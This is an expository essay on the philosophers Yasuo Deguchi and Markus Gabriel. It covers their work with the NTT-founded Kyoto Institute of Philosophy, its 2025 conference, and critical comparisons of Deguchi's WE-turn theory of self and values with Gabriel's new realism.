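# Yasuo Deguchi and Markus Gabriel on the self, shared values and artificial intelligence

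## How Deguchi and Gabriel came to work together in Kyoto

Yasuo Deguchi is a professor of philosophy at Kyoto University, and Markus Gabriel holds a chair of philosophy at the University of Bonn. Since 2024 they have worked together through the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, an association that Deguchi set up with the Japanese telecommunications company NTT and that Gabriel advises. Deguchi works on the self and on Buddhist thought. Gabriel defends realism, both about what exists and about moral values. Both address the institute's main question of which values a society should hold besides economic ones, and what happens to those values as artificial intelligence spreads.

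### Two careers

Deguchi worked on statistics before he turned to the self. His fields, according to Kyoto University's *Yasuo Deguchi*, include Kant, the philosophy of probability, East Asian Buddhism and the Kyoto School, the circle of twentieth-century Japanese philosophers around Kitarō Nishida. He joined the university in 2002, became a full professor in 2015 and is now dean of its Graduate School of Letters. The publication list in Kyoto University's *Deguchi, Yasuo* includes a 2001 paper called "Randomise Doctors, Not Patients!" and, from 2005, joint work with the philosophers Jay Garfield and Graham Priest on contradictions in Buddhist texts. In 2008 the three argued that some of those texts should be read as dialetheist, meaning that they hold certain contradictions to be true. Deguchi uses modern logic to study figures such as Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Zen master, and calls this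 kind of work "analytic Asian philosophy". By August 2018 he was lecturing under the title "Self as We".

Deguchi now calls his position the WE-turn. It holds that the proper subject of action, selfhood, responsibility and other values is a "WE" that includes the "I", not the "I" alone. It starts from the premise, stated in Deguchi (2024), *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ*, that no one can perform any bodily action alone.

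Gabriel rose faster. He wrote his doctorate at Heidelberg on the late work of the German idealist Schelling, became a professor at the New School for Social Research in New York in 2008 and moved to the Bonn chair a year later, according to Tech Europe's *Prof. Dr. Markus Gabriel* and a Japanese profile of him. He has directed Bonn's International Center for Philosophy since 2012 and its Center for Science and Thought, which he founded, since 2017. He is something of a public figure in Japan. The Japanese profile, in Keidanren's *望ましい未来社会の創造に向けて* ("Toward the creation of a desirable future society"), calls *Why the World Does Not Exist* a bestseller of a kind rare for philosophy. The profile accompanies a 2023 conversation between Gabriel and Masakazu Tokura, then chair of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

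Gabriel calls his position new realism. Its central notion is the field of sense, a domain in which things appear, and he holds that to exist is to appear in some field of sense. For example, a geologist mapping the soil between France and Germany will find no border there, and a physicist will find none among the particles. But the border exists in the field of law, and a smuggler who crosses it commits a real offence. For Gabriel, the border is real even though the geologist cannot find it, because physics is only one field of sense. It is also not a matter of opinion, since people can be wrong about where it runs. The same idea explains the bestseller's odd title. "The world", meaning the domain that contains everything, would have to appear in some field to exist, and Gabriel holds that no field contains all the others.

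This puts Gabriel between two older camps: metaphysicians, who in his sense look for the one true reality beneath appearances, and constructivists, who think that people make the facts with their concepts. In *Is New Realism Enough as Philosophy of Intercultural Cooperation?*, Iwauchi describes Gabriel's position as a philosophy of both diversity and universality, but questions whether it can support cooperation between cultures. Gabriel extends his realism to ethics in *Moral Progress in Dark Times*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the book's central claim as that there are universal, objective moral values that human beings can grasp. The reviewer also points out a large omission: Gabriel does not address what exactly makes a moral claim true, or how anyone knows that it is.

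### An institute founded by a telephone company and a philosopher

NTT and Deguchi founded the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy on 18 July 2023 as its only two founding members, and it started work on 1 August. NTT (2023) described its objective as research into "a paraconsistent world with diverse values". The term "paraconsistent" comes from logic. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a contradictory theory is worthless. A paraconsistent logic blocks that inference, so a theory can contain a contradiction without implying every statement. Applied to society, the idea is that Western and East Asian values may conflict and still coexist. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy established by NTT* (2023), the institute was founded in response to divisions between East and West and between North and South, which the pandemic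 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had deepened.

Deguchi became the programme's director. His two associate directors were Garfield and Priest, who co-wrote his work on contradiction. NTT listed a board of two of its employees, Seiji Ikuta and Kumiko Omori. Gabriel had no post in the programme.

It is only partly clear how Gabriel came to have a role at the institute. On 13 January 2024 Deguchi opened a workshop in Kyoto at which Yuichiro Tsujiguchi compared Dōgen's account of being and world with Gabriel's. Kyoto University's *Workshop on the World Philosophy program* (2024) does not list Gabriel among the speakers. A month later Deguchi presented the WE-turn at a Japanese-German academic colloquium. By October 2024 the institute had appointed Gabriel its Senior Global Advisor, according to The Japan News' *International conference on Philosophy for Age of AI* (2024). By then Deguchi shared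 the chair of the institute with Jun Sawada, chairman of NTT. In little over a year, NTT had gone from holding board seats to jointly leading the institute.

Gabriel's day-to-day work as adviser is less clear than his title. The institute announced him as a speaker at its first conference. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose humanities programme took part, named him with the two co-chairs when it described who led the event. He brings the institute an international reputation and a philosophical position that Deguchi's older collaborators do not hold.

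Gabriel's book defends moral values that hold for everyone, which seems hard to reconcile with part of the institute's mission statement. The statement, on the American fundraising page *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy*, calls for a "multilayered society of values", in which several kinds of value count, not only economic value. It also holds that questions such as what genuine happiness is have "no single correct answer", and it refers to a "contradictory coexistence" of values. The contrast comes from separate texts, and neither man raises it with the other in them. It may also be milder than it looks, because a moral realist can accept many good ways to live and still insist that cruelty is wrong in all of them. But a contradiction between values is more than variety, and a moral realist has to say whether two objective moral truths can contradict each other.

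At least some of the money comes from business. NTT planned from the outset to invite partner companies from February 2024. Congrès Inc.'s *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025* (2026), a report by the firm that ran the conference, mentions many Japanese and foreign corporations as supporting members, and MIT's *The Nikkei and Asahi Shinbun feature Wiebke Denecke's call for Social Renewal* (2025) calls the institute "business-backed". NTT's founding announcement doesn't give an amount. Individuals can also donate, and the fundraising page shows a donor called Robert Thomson, who has the same name as the News Corp chief executive who attended the conference.

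### The Kyoto Conference of September 2025

The institute held its first Kyoto Conference on 23 and 24 September 2025 at the Kyoto International Conference Center, after a reception on the evening of the 22nd. Congrès counted about 600 participants, while MIT counted about 300 from some twenty countries. MIT lists panels including "AI and the Question of the Human", "Trust and Governance", "Reconstructing Democracy" and "Industry as a Driver of Social Change". Attendees included the executive chairman of Hitachi, the chief executive of Ericsson, the president of the Yomiuri newspaper group, the governor of Kyoto Prefecture and the presidents of Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo.

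Roundtables took up much of the two days. About ten people and a facilitator sat at each table for about forty minutes. Every table had simultaneous interpretation, an arrangement Congrès had never attempted before. One room's theme was "Cultural Diversity and Universal Values" and another's was "Human-Technology Symbiosis", according to Kyoto International Conference Center's *1st Kyoto Conference*. The first theme is very nearly the question on which the institute's mission statement and Gabriel's moral realism differ.

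Sawada opened the conference by expressing hope for "ongoing opportunities for dialogue between industry and philosophy". Deguchi then gave the keynote, in which he said that one mission of the institute is to propose diverse, multilayered values and "to realize a society in which those values are implemented". Helping to put values into practice is an unusual aim for philosophers. Many would accept that their work is to examine values, and some that it is to propose them. Deguchi needs companies and officials to take part if the institute is to achieve this aim.

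Only one example survives from Gabriel's contribution to the conference. Kyoto University's *Buddhist AI Chatbot “BuddhaBot” developed by Prof. Kumagai featured in Nikkei* (2025), citing an article in the business newspaper Nikkei, reports that Gabriel mentioned BuddhaBot, a Buddhist chatbot built by Seiji Kumagai's team at the university. He gave it as a case of AI that could contribute to humanity's moral progress when people use it as a form of ethical intelligence. The example came from the host's own university, but it still suggests that Gabriel, a moral realist, thinks a machine based on one religious tradition could help people reach moral knowledge that is open to everyone.

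Another speaker, Wiebke Denecke, who leads MIT's Global Humanities Initiative and chaired the panel on arts and culture, warned that developers are training some models on poor translations of classics and scriptures. She called using such systems for training or professional purposes dangerous. Her warning is relevant to Gabriel's example, BuddhaBot, because what a user learns from a scriptural chatbot depends on the text its builders used. She was not answering Gabriel, as far as the published accounts show, and she did not name BuddhaBot.

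In 2023 NTT announced plans for a "Kyoto Declaration", to come from the 2024 financial year onward, but neither Congrès nor MIT mentions one in its account of the conference. According to MIT, the participants went beyond asking whether AI is a companion or a tool, and asked what humanity can still call valuable in an age of intelligent machines. The conference did not adopt this summary, and MIT was itself a participant with further joint projects in planning. During the conference, Kyoto's mayor, Koji Matsui, held a separate meeting on a philosophical charter meant to guide the city's government for the next twenty-five years. MIT reports that the institute had inspired that meeting.

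### What the two have done together

The record of their work together includes:

- **2024:** Gabriel becomes Senior Global Advisor of the institute that Deguchi co-chairs.
- **22 October 2024:** The institute announces the Kyoto Conference, with both men among the expected speakers.
- **23–24 September 2025:** Both take part in the conference, Deguchi as co-chair and keynote speaker, Gabriel as adviser.
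- **By November 2025:** A jointly written book, *What Philosophy Can Do for Future Society*, appears among Deguchi's recent works in Kyoto University's *Humanities for a Multilayered Society of Values* (2025), which names the publisher but gives no year.

Deguchi and Gabriel also spoke separately at several related events. Deguchi spoke on the multilayered society of values at the institute's founding symposium in January 2024, before Gabriel's appointment was public. On 17 November 2025 he lectured at a seminar marking a partnership agreement that Kyoto University and the institute had signed in June; the main guest was the Yale philosopher L.A. Paul, and Gabriel was not on the programme. According to phil.cologne's *Ethical Intelligence*, Gabriel presented his book *Ethische Intelligenz* in Cologne on 8 June 2026, with the journalist Alexander Görlach as host. The book argues that AI systems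 can improve people's moral judgement. In *Dualism and Non-Duality in the Age of AI*, the programme for a winter institute in Kyoto, Gabriel's university, Bonn, cites the WE-turn as a recent example of a metaphysics that treats reality as interconnected.

### Philosophy with corporate members

Akira Shimada, NTT's president in 2023, openly tied the institute's founding to the company's plans. NTT expected its optical network and semiconductor technology to be in wide use in the 2030s, and it wanted to develop "a set of values to guide technology policy" with Kyoto University. JST said the institute was meant to produce global value standards that companies could use as medium- to long-term guidelines. NTT has a large stake in how governments and customers judge new technology, and it helped to found and now helps to lead a body that proposes the standards for judging it.

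Deguchi was lecturing on "Self as We" five years before the institute existed, and Gabriel published *Moral Progress in Dark Times* in German in 2020, which does not fit the suspicion that the sponsors simply bought the philosophy. But Deguchi's ties to industry are also older than the institute, and companies have been among his audiences and research partners for much of the time he has been developing the theory. He lectured to Hitachi researchers in December 2017 and spoke in January 2020 about Kyoto University's joint research with NTT and Hitachi. He gave the 2024 lecture on the premise behind the WE-turn at a symposium of the laboratory that Hitachi runs with the university, and two months later he presented the WE-turn to the advertising group Hakuhodo DY.

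Influence over which questions get asked is harder to rule out. Shimada assumed that new technology will transform society, and looked to philosophy for a framework to guide its development and deployment. None of the panel titles that MIT lists is about when a company should hold a technology back. Deguchi does not sound as if he is protecting a sponsor, though. In his lecture slides *人とAIのあるべき関係*, posted by Japan's communications ministry, he calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology", one that its makers do not fully control and that the public has to accept after the fact. Yet the remedy he proposes is a better relationship between people and AI, a fellowship, which a technology company can accept more easily than a ban.

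The institute presents its mixed membership as a strength. Its mission statement says that people from industry, government, universities and the public formed it to build a worldwide movement. Neither that statement nor NTT's founding announcement contains a rule that keeps member companies out of research decisions or protects a philosopher whose conclusions a member dislikes. Deguchi and Gabriel have more freedom than a junior researcher on the institute's payroll would have, because both hold university chairs.

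## Who rides the bicycle: two accounts of the self

For years Deguchi published his work on the WE-turn almost entirely in Japanese. In 2025 the journal Open Philosophy gave it a special issue, edited by Rein Raud of Tallinn University. The main paper is *The WE-turn of Action* (2025), in which Deguchi sets out the argument in numbered steps. The other contributors had versions of it in advance and wrote their articles in response. The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy helped fund Deguchi's paper and at least two of the responses, both of which criticise him.

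### Three premises and a bicycle

Deguchi uses the example of riding a bicycle because it looks like something one person does. He then lists what else the ride needs: tyres that hold, a chain that stays on, roads and signals, and people to look after them. It depends on the people who invented and improved the bicycle, some of them now dead, and on the factories that make bicycles and the shops that sell them. The rider also needs oxygen, air pressure and gravity. Deguchi calls all of these agents, "whether intentional or merely causal". In his sense, an agent is anything that contributes to the action, even if it has no mind.

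The agents also have to work in step with one another, and when they do, Deguchi calls them a multi-agent system. If the ride needs an agent, that agent belongs to the system, and if the ride can do without it, it doesn't. From there the argument to "we ride" has three premises:

1. No one can perform a bodily action alone. This is the incapability thesis, and the list of what a ride needs is the evidence for it.
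2. The doer of an action is whatever is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. A doer need not be aware of doing anything.

The rider is necessary for the ride but not sufficient, because a rider with no air and no road goes nowhere. So the rider fails the test for being the doer. The whole system passes, because the ride happens when, and only when, every necessary agent is in place and working with the others. Under the third premise, a system that includes an "I" is a "WE", and one without an "I" is an impersonal "THEY". This premise is meant to answer the worry that it may seem absurd to credit an action to a collection of people, asphalt and gravity that has no mind of its own. Since the system includes the rider's "I", it is a "WE", and the ride is something "we" do.

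Deguchi admits that he probably can't persuade anyone who takes it as an axiom that doers must be able to know what they are doing. He tries to reassure them with two restrictions. First, nobody may attribute consciousness to the system. He finds a precedent in the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 described a partnership of people and computers that would think as no human brain had, without supposing that the partnership was conscious. Second, only a system that necessarily includes conscious beings, "and humans in particular", can be a doer. A typhoon therefore has effects but performs no actions.

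### From "we ride" to "we think"

Deguchi extends the argument to the mind by adding the premise that thinking, intending and deciding are bodily actions, since all of them require the body to do something. If so, nobody thinks alone either, and "I think" becomes "we think". Deguchi claims that language, the news and other people's opinions are equal members of the "we" that thinks, which is a stronger claim than most people would accept, namely that these things influence what a person thinks.

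The "I" still has a special position. It is the only member that always knows, as the thinking happens, that it is taking part. It is also always there at the final moment of a decision, when other members may have dropped out. Deguchi suspects that people have mistaken this constant presence for sole authorship.

Deguchi adopts a view he finds in cognitive science, that the self is the doer of bodily actions. If the doer is the "WE", then so is the self. He writes this as I ∈ WE = Self, where ∈ means "is a member of". He contrasts it with a formula he draws from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, I = WE = Self, in which the "I" is identical to the whole. In Deguchi's formula, the "I" is only a member of the self, so the individual remains distinct from the group.

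Read literally, the formula has odd results. Every action has its own system, and Deguchi accepts that instances of "WE" constantly appear and disappear around a person. Someone who cycles to work and then writes a letter would therefore have two different selves, and two people carrying a table upstairs would share a self until they put the table down. Any continuity has to come from the "I", which Deguchi divides into four layers.

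The lowest is a smaller system that does the rider's share of the work. It includes muscles, nerves and intelligence, but also the rider's ancestors and the oxygen in the air. The incapability thesis applies again, because the rider can't turn the pedals alone. It then applies to the muscles, and so on down. Deguchi concludes in *"WE-Turn" of Freedom to "WE-Standard" for Ethics of AI and Robots* that the "I" and its fellow members are "infinitesimal agents".

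The next layer is the self of a single moment of consciousness. Its model is the "aching me", a person in pain. Pain works as an alarm, so it has to distinguish the body sharply from whatever is hurting it. Deguchi thinks squid and octopuses have at least a prototype of this layer. Above it is the "I" that continues from one moment to the next. He cites depersonalisation disorder as evidence that the two layers are distinct, because, as he reads the condition, patients still have the momentary self but the continuing one has stopped working. The top layer is the hero of the story a person tells about their own life, a fictional character shaped partly by society.

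The sharp edges of the "aching me" hide the plural, blurry system underneath. Deguchi calls the resulting sense of being a single, separate thing a "natural illusion" that evolved because it helps animals survive. He doesn't insist on the details of the four layers, and says other accounts of the "I" would also fit the WE-turn.

### Two wrestlers and the ground they stand on

The incapability thesis is easy to accept, since hardly anyone believes that cyclists supply their own gravity. The conclusion is much harder to accept, and the step from the thesis to the conclusion depends mostly on the rule that the doer of an action is whatever is necessary and sufficient for it. Deguchi considers this rule fairly obvious and supports it with one example, sumo.

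A sumo bout needs two wrestlers but no spectator. One wrestler can't do sumo alone, and the Japanese term for trying to, "one person sumo", refers to a comic act. Deguchi concludes that the two wrestlers together are the doer, and that they alone make up the multi-agent system.

If the cyclist's system includes the conditions that make cycling possible, though, the wrestlers' system must include more than the two wrestlers. Wrestling also requires ground to stand on, air to breathe, gravity to bring a thrown wrestler down, and someone to have invented the sport.

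One way to reconcile the examples is to take such conditions for granted and count only what has to be added to them. Two wrestlers are then enough for sumo. But by the same count, the bicycle ride needs only a rider and a bicycle, and jogging or singing a solo needs only one person. Deguchi says that nobody jogs or sings a solo alone, so he can't use this reading without giving up the incapability thesis.

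He could instead count every necessary condition in both cases and treat the sumo example as a simplification. That would give him the single rule his conclusion needs, but the example would no longer support it. People readily agree that the pair does the wrestling because wrestling is something two people do to each other. Few would say the same of a collection that also included the floor, the oxygen and the inventors of the sport.

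It is also unclear where a system ends. Deguchi first says that it is "simple to determine" what belongs to one. Later in the same paper he says that no one can clearly determine the boundary, because a counterexample just outside any proposed line can always undermine it. Perhaps he means that the rule is simple to state but hard to apply. But even stating it takes some care, because it has to specify whether the ride needs this bicycle or only some bicycle. The rider could have borrowed another, and if the inventor had died young, somebody else might well have invented the bicycle.

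Two other writers in the special issue noticed the same difficulty. One, broadly friendly to the WE-turn, asks how to keep the list of conditions from going on forever or stopping at an arbitrary point. The other, who approaches the subject through the study of signs in living things, argues that any list of contributors to an action will include too many or too few.

### Raud's ambulance and Nishida's contradiction

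Raud looks for a better way to decide which agents count as part of a system. When an ambulance is on its way to a patient, the crew, the van, the drugs and the uniforms clearly belong to the system. But the ambulance gets through quickly on empty streets at dawn and may get stuck at rush hour, so the absence of traffic might seem to belong too. To settle what counts, Raud draws on Raimo Tuomela, a philosopher of collective action, who distinguished people acting on their own account from people acting as members of a group. Raud extends this distinction to things. A van becomes an ambulance when someone paints it and fits a siren, much as a medical graduate becomes a doctor on duty by putting on a white coat. For Raud, a system consists of whatever has taken on a role in it and accepted, or at least undergone, the limits that come with the role.

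This might let a single rule cover both the bicycle and the wrestlers. A ring built for sumo has a role in the bout, and so does a road in the ride. Gravity presumably has none, since nobody brought it in for the bout and nothing about it changes when the bout begins. Raud offers the idea as a complement to Deguchi's theory, but accepting it would leave Deguchi with a much smaller "WE", and someone singing alone on a hillside might not have one at all.

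Raud also disputes the requirement that a human be present. The philosophers Jane Bennett and Mercedes Valmisa, whom he compares with Deguchi, do not impose it, and Valmisa counts everything that any entity does as an action. Raud thinks the requirement comes from humans telling the story from their own point of view. When an animal eats fruit and drops the seeds somewhere else, we can say that the tree has reproduced or that the animal has had a meal. The two descriptions are equally correct, and neither requires a human. Raud grants that putting a human at the centre helps Deguchi to explain what people do and to identify when an action has failed, but he thinks it makes the theory less able to explain everything else.

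Deguchi's text supports Raud's position more than Deguchi's own. None of the three premises mentions humans. Deguchi adds the restriction to humans afterwards, to reassure readers who fear that typhoons will count as doers. And if squid have a prototype of the conscious "I", it is hard to see why a system with a squid at its centre should be disqualified.

Raud also objects that Deguchi does not take the WE-turn far enough. Deguchi holds that only the "I" is always present when a decision becomes final. Raud gives the example of a falconer, whose decisions in the field draw on years of working with hawks. The hawks are present in the falconer's skill, even when a decision becomes final. Raud therefore wants Deguchi to treat the "I" as something built up over time through dealings with others. Otherwise, he warns, a fully formed "I" can seem to enter the system from outside, which is the picture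 Deguchi set out to replace.

Two other contributors compare Deguchi with Nishida, the Kyoto School's founder. Both philosophers describe a self that is embodied and part of a larger whole, but Nishida begins from contradiction. For him, the world in which people act is subjective and objective at once, and a person becomes an "I" only by recognising a "Thou" who is absolutely other. Deguchi begins from a claim that anyone can check against ordinary experience and adds only the premises he needs. Although he has worked on contradictions in Buddhist texts, he takes no position on whether reality itself is contradictory.

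The two contributors credit Deguchi with being easier to examine than Nishida. But they object that none of his four layers is an "I" that can be in real tension with the whole, as Kant's autonomous person can. If such an "I" conflicted with the "WE", Deguchi would have to leave it out of his system or treat it as a fictional character. A third contributor similarly objects that Deguchi subordinates the "I" to a "WE" that precedes it.

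Deguchi gives a partial answer in the paper. He argues that the "I" and the "WE" need each other, because a system without an "I" would only be a "THEY". But the "I" could be indispensable and still be unable to object, just as the bicycle is indispensable to the ride but cannot object to it. The special issue contains no reply from Deguchi to his critics, and he does not appear to have published one since.

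### An animal with an opinion about itself

Gabriel's account of the self has a different starting point from Deguchi's. He developed it in works on the mind and on realism, so the contrast between the two accounts comes from separate texts, not from a debate between the philosophers.

In Edge's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Gabriel asks what Pope Francis, who believes in an immortal soul, has in common with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who doesn't. Gabriel thinks belief in the soul is a mistake but that both men are human in exactly the same sense, so being human can't depend on having the right theory of what a human is. His answer is that both can form an account of how they fit into reality as a whole. On this view, a human being is an animal that sometimes leads its life in light of such an account.

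Gabriel's *Neo-Existentialism* gives the position its name. He denies that the natural sciences could ever explain the human mind completely, and argues that part of having a mind is continually producing new vocabularies for describing oneself as having one. Charles Taylor, Jocelyn Benoist and Andrea Kern challenge the argument in the same volume, and Gabriel answers them with a theory of "self-constitution". In *Diverse Cultures, Universal Capacity*, an interview that followed up his filmed encounter with a Japanese android in 2018, he traces the capacity for self-description to the human organism and attributes only the variety of its expression to culture.

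Gabriel accepts that some part of his brain must exist for him to exist, but that makes it a condition for the self, not the self itself. In the Edge text, he denies that humans are strictly identical to any material system, and he also rejects the idea of a mind that exists independently of matter.

His more distinctive argument is about words. Before looking for the smallest part of the brain that consciousness requires, a neuroscientist has to decide what "consciousness" means. The German and French words for it don't mean quite the same thing, and Chinese has at least five. Brains evolved long before English did, so there is no reason to expect one meaning of an English word to match one thing in the brain. Gabriel calls this the "hardest problem". It is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the mind is something other than the brain. Scientists have often started with a muddled word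 and improved it as they learned more, and a neuroscientist can choose one meaning, say "subjective experience", and study that. Gabriel is right to reply that choosing a favourite meaning doesn't guarantee a good question, but the question may still be a good one.

Gabriel once held that an AI system only models thinking, but Jelinek reports in *Can AI Scale Ethics?* that Gabriel has now withdrawn this claim. The change fits his view of the brain, since he never identified thinking with neurons and so has less reason to insist that thinking requires them.

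Gabriel's point about the brain is similar to Deguchi's about the rider, since both warn against mistaking a necessary part for the whole. But Deguchi then adds the other necessary parts and calls the total the self. For Gabriel, the fact that oxygen makes a person possible is no reason to count it as part of who the person is. The closest thing in Deguchi's scheme to Gabriel's self is the hero of the life story. Deguchi puts that character on the top layer and calls it a fiction, while for Gabriel the ability to give such an account of oneself is what makes someone human.

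Deguchi and Gabriel also treat illusion differently. Gabriel holds that a critic who calls belief in the soul an illusion must explain how the illusion arose. The illusion also can't be hardwired and impossible to overcome, or nobody could claim to have seen through it. If the same requirements apply to the separate "I", Deguchi meets the first with his account of pain. The second seems harder for him to meet, because he calls the illusion unavoidable yet claims to have seen through it. He could answer that a person can recognize an illusion and still experience it, as when someone measures two lines, finds them equal and still sees one as longer.

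### A guideline or a fact

Deguchi takes no position on whether the "WE" that rides the bicycle exists. It could be an abstract object, a sum of its parts or merely a useful device for explaining actions. He also leaves open whether agents exist, so a reader who thinks they don't can still use the word. He calls this approach metaphysical minimalism. He takes it because the "WE" is supposed to be a "guideline" for living, and he wants people to be able to adopt it whatever else they believe about reality.

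Deguchi is more candid in an earlier summary of the theory, *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life*. He presents it as a thought experiment and writes that the shift from "I" to "we" is essential from an ethical standpoint, "not for the sake of factual accuracy". He hoped it might ease the solitude of people who see themselves as self-contained individuals acting entirely on their own.

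The WE-turn needs a different defence depending on whether it is a guideline or a thesis. If it is a guideline, Deguchi needs to show that people who follow it live better. He hopes they do but gives no evidence. If it is a thesis, its three premises have to be true, and the problem with the wrestlers matters a great deal. The 2025 paper moves between the two. It calls the "I" without a "WE" an illusion and the solitary actor a contradiction in terms, which are strong claims for a guideline. Deguchi also describes the boundaries of the "WE" as "ontologically determined", meaning fixed in reality even though nobody can locate them. It is hard to see how a "WE" that may not exist could have fixed boundaries.

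Gabriel's programme rules out this kind of neutrality. Its first tenet, in the Edge text, is that people can know reality as it is in itself. If someone knows that they have two hands, then they have two hands. He also asks for a principled distinction between words that refer to something and words that don't. Deguchi deliberately leaves open whether "WE" and "agent" refer to anything.

Gabriel might still accept the "WE". He holds that unicorns exist in films, just as borders exist in the field of law, and he could probably find a field of sense in which a rider, a bicycle and a road crew make up one thing. He would also count the hero of Deguchi's life story as real, as a character. But whether "I" ride or "we" ride would then have a right answer, and people could get it wrong. Deguchi can recommend the "WE" to someone who doubts that it exists, because it may still make that person less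 lonely. For Gabriel, that comfort presumably wouldn't show that the "WE" exists, since he thinks belief in an immortal soul is mistaken even though it consoles many people.

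## Two papers on where values come from

In 2025, issue 614 of Kyoto's *Journal of Philosophical Studies* (*Tetsugaku Kenkyu*) included papers on values by Deguchi and Gabriel, along with a paper by Takashi Sugiyama on the eighteenth-century philosopher Baumgarten. Deguchi's paper is "The WE-turn of Values: Principles", and Gabriel's is "The Universal as Ongoing Achievement: How our Multilayered Society Generates Value Knowledge". Neither is titled as a reply to the other.

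Both men were continuing earlier work. Deguchi had promised the values paper in his article on action, where he compares the WE-turn to a row of dominoes, in which responsibility, rights and freedom also shift to the "WE" once the doer of an action is a "WE". He had already worked through the whole sequence in *From Incapability to WE-turn* (2023), a chapter that doesn't mention Gabriel. Gabriel's title takes up the moral realism of *Moral Progress in Dark Times* and adds "multilayered society", a phrase Deguchi had been using for years. The comparison between them rests mainly on these earlier works.

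### Sharing out the blame

On the usual view, people are responsible for what they do of their own accord, and less responsible the more someone else made them do it. Deguchi thinks this turns autonomy into a zero-sum game, in which any control others have is control the individual lacks. He argues that if nobody acts alone, the members of a "WE" are already cooperating, whether they mean to or not, and so are no longer in a zero-sum game. He replaces the usual view with a consequentialist one, in which the outcome of the action is what counts and the "WE" as a whole is responsible for it.

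Deguchi weights each member's share by the kind of agent it is and how much it contributed. If a cyclist injures a pedestrian, the cyclist bears the heaviest share. If a faulty part contributed, someone should replace it, and if a stone did, someone should clear it off the road. Deguchi calls this holding the part and the stone accountable, but the term seems unnecessary for ordinary repairs and road clearing.

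His other example is more persuasive. When a stranger commits a crime in the next town, the offender is usually the most responsible, but if poverty helped to cause the crime, everyone else in that society has some duty to address poverty. This looks like a different sort of responsibility, though, because the others ought to help prevent future crimes but aren't guilty of this one. Kato, Deguchi and Hiroi, in *WE協同企業体の構想* ("A plan for WE cooperative enterprises"), distinguish responsibility for the past from responsibility for a future that people can still change. The 2023 chapter would be clearer if it made this distinction too.

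Deguchi holds that only those who have responsibilities can have rights, and that no rights exist apart from action, so rights are "ours" before they are "mine". On his view, every member of a "WE", including animals, artefacts and the natural environment, has some responsibility and therefore some rights, though moral agents have weightier rights than the rest.

Under that weighting, a newborn baby would seem to have lighter rights than an adult, because it isn't yet a moral agent. Yet most people think a baby has a stronger claim to protection, because it can do so little for itself. Deguchi offers part of an answer in the article on action, where he criticises modern Western philosophers for locating human dignity in what individuals can do, and argues that people are irreplaceable to a "WE" because of what they can't do alone. A baby has that kind of dignity as fully as anyone. But when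 Deguchi weights rights by role and moral agency, he doesn't take inability into account.

### Softening the "WE"

Goodness also belongs first to the "WE", which is good if it brings about good consequences. Deguchi finds it easier to define a bad "WE", and his model is totalitarianism. He includes both the communist kind in Orwell's *1984* and the capitalist kind, ruled by efficiency, that the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard described. A totalitarian "WE" is hostile to outsiders and puts too much pressure on its members. Deguchi calls both faults "hardness", because the group has a hard shell and forces its members into a rigid shape. A good "WE" is one that has softened, and a good person belongs to such a "WE" or helps to soften a hard one.

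He defines freedom in the same way, after comparing three older ideas of it. For Western philosophers, freedom has mostly meant autonomy, which concerns how an action starts. A Mahayana Buddhist tradition uses the word *ishvara*, meaning a master or god, for the Buddha's unlimited power to act. In Daoism, freedom is a kind of sauntering, in which a person acts unbound by rules. Each describes freedom from something bad, and Deguchi concludes that what counts as a bad constraint varies between cultures.

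In Deguchi's own version, which he has also presented in a talk as an alternative to individual autonomy, an action is free if it makes the "WE" less totalitarian. Someone who joins a fascist militia entirely by choice isn't acting freely in this sense, because joining makes the "WE" more totalitarian.

Deguchi can call this freedom because he adopts what he calls neo-Romanticism, the thesis that goodness, well-being and freedom are by definition the same thing. (The original Romantics tried to unite truth, goodness and beauty, but he doesn't follow them because he thinks beauty can be wicked.) He defines goodness as softness and derives the other two definitions from it. Well-being then means acting well together, and consists in softening the "WE" smoothly.

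A dissident who prints leaflets against a dictatorship until the police arrest her poses a problem for this identity. What she did was good because she was trying to soften her "WE", but it didn't go smoothly. She therefore has goodness without well-being, which the definition rules out. Deguchi also holds that a person is bad simply by being a member of a totalitarian "WE", which would make her bad as well as good. He could avoid both results by dropping the membership rule and allowing a person to have one of the three values without the others. He would lose neo-Romanticism, but the idea of softening doesn't depend on it.

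### How a universal value can be news

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In Gabriel's version, these truths hold for all human beings at all times, although propaganda and ideology can hide them.

This explains how a moral fact can be universal and still be new to people. Jupiter had moons before Galileo saw them. In the same way, a realist can hold that slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even if few free Athenians thought so, and that people learned this later. The comparison with astronomy is limited, because moral facts are about how people should live and treat one another, and instruments can't observe them.

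"The Universal as Ongoing Achievement" is a puzzling title for a moral realist to choose, because nobody has to achieve a fact that already holds. The subtitle suggests a solution, since it describes society as generating *knowledge* of values. On this reading, a value can apply to everyone long before everyone recognises it, and people have to work to achieve that recognition.

Different cultures could then contribute what each is well placed to notice. Astronomers in Chile can see stars that astronomers in Norway can't, but the stars exist regardless of where the observer is. A society in which families look after the old at home may have noticed duties that other societies neglect. It may also have overlooked the burden on the daughters who do most of the work, which outsiders might see more quickly. Moral progress would come from combining such observations, and the bookseller preigu's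 summary of *Moral Progress in Dark Times* describes it as something that humanity achieves through cooperation. Gabriel has worked in that spirit himself, joining Horn and other colleagues in *Towards a New Enlightenment* to make the case for "future-oriented humanities".

### Two meanings of "multilayered"

Deguchi was using the phrase "multilayered society of values" before the Kyoto Institute existed. A slide in Deguchi (2023), *WEターン*, lists a 2022–2028 research project that aims to get from East Asian thought to such a society. Kato and colleagues give the institute's definition as a society in which people around the world acknowledge one another's diverse values, coexist and cooperate. This definition covers how people with different values should live together, but not whether any of those values are true.

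Deguchi is more explicit in the 2023 chapter. The volume's editor, Andrej Zwitter, and a co-author had asked what people need to know in order to direct science towards the good. Deguchi replies that there can never be only one correct answer, and rewrites the question as "What should we propose (not: what should we know)". Gabriel's title, by contrast, presents value knowledge as something a multilayered society produces. The two men were writing in separate works and not answering each other, but they disagree about whether the layers hold proposals, as Deguchi thinks, or are sources of knowledge, as Gabriel does.

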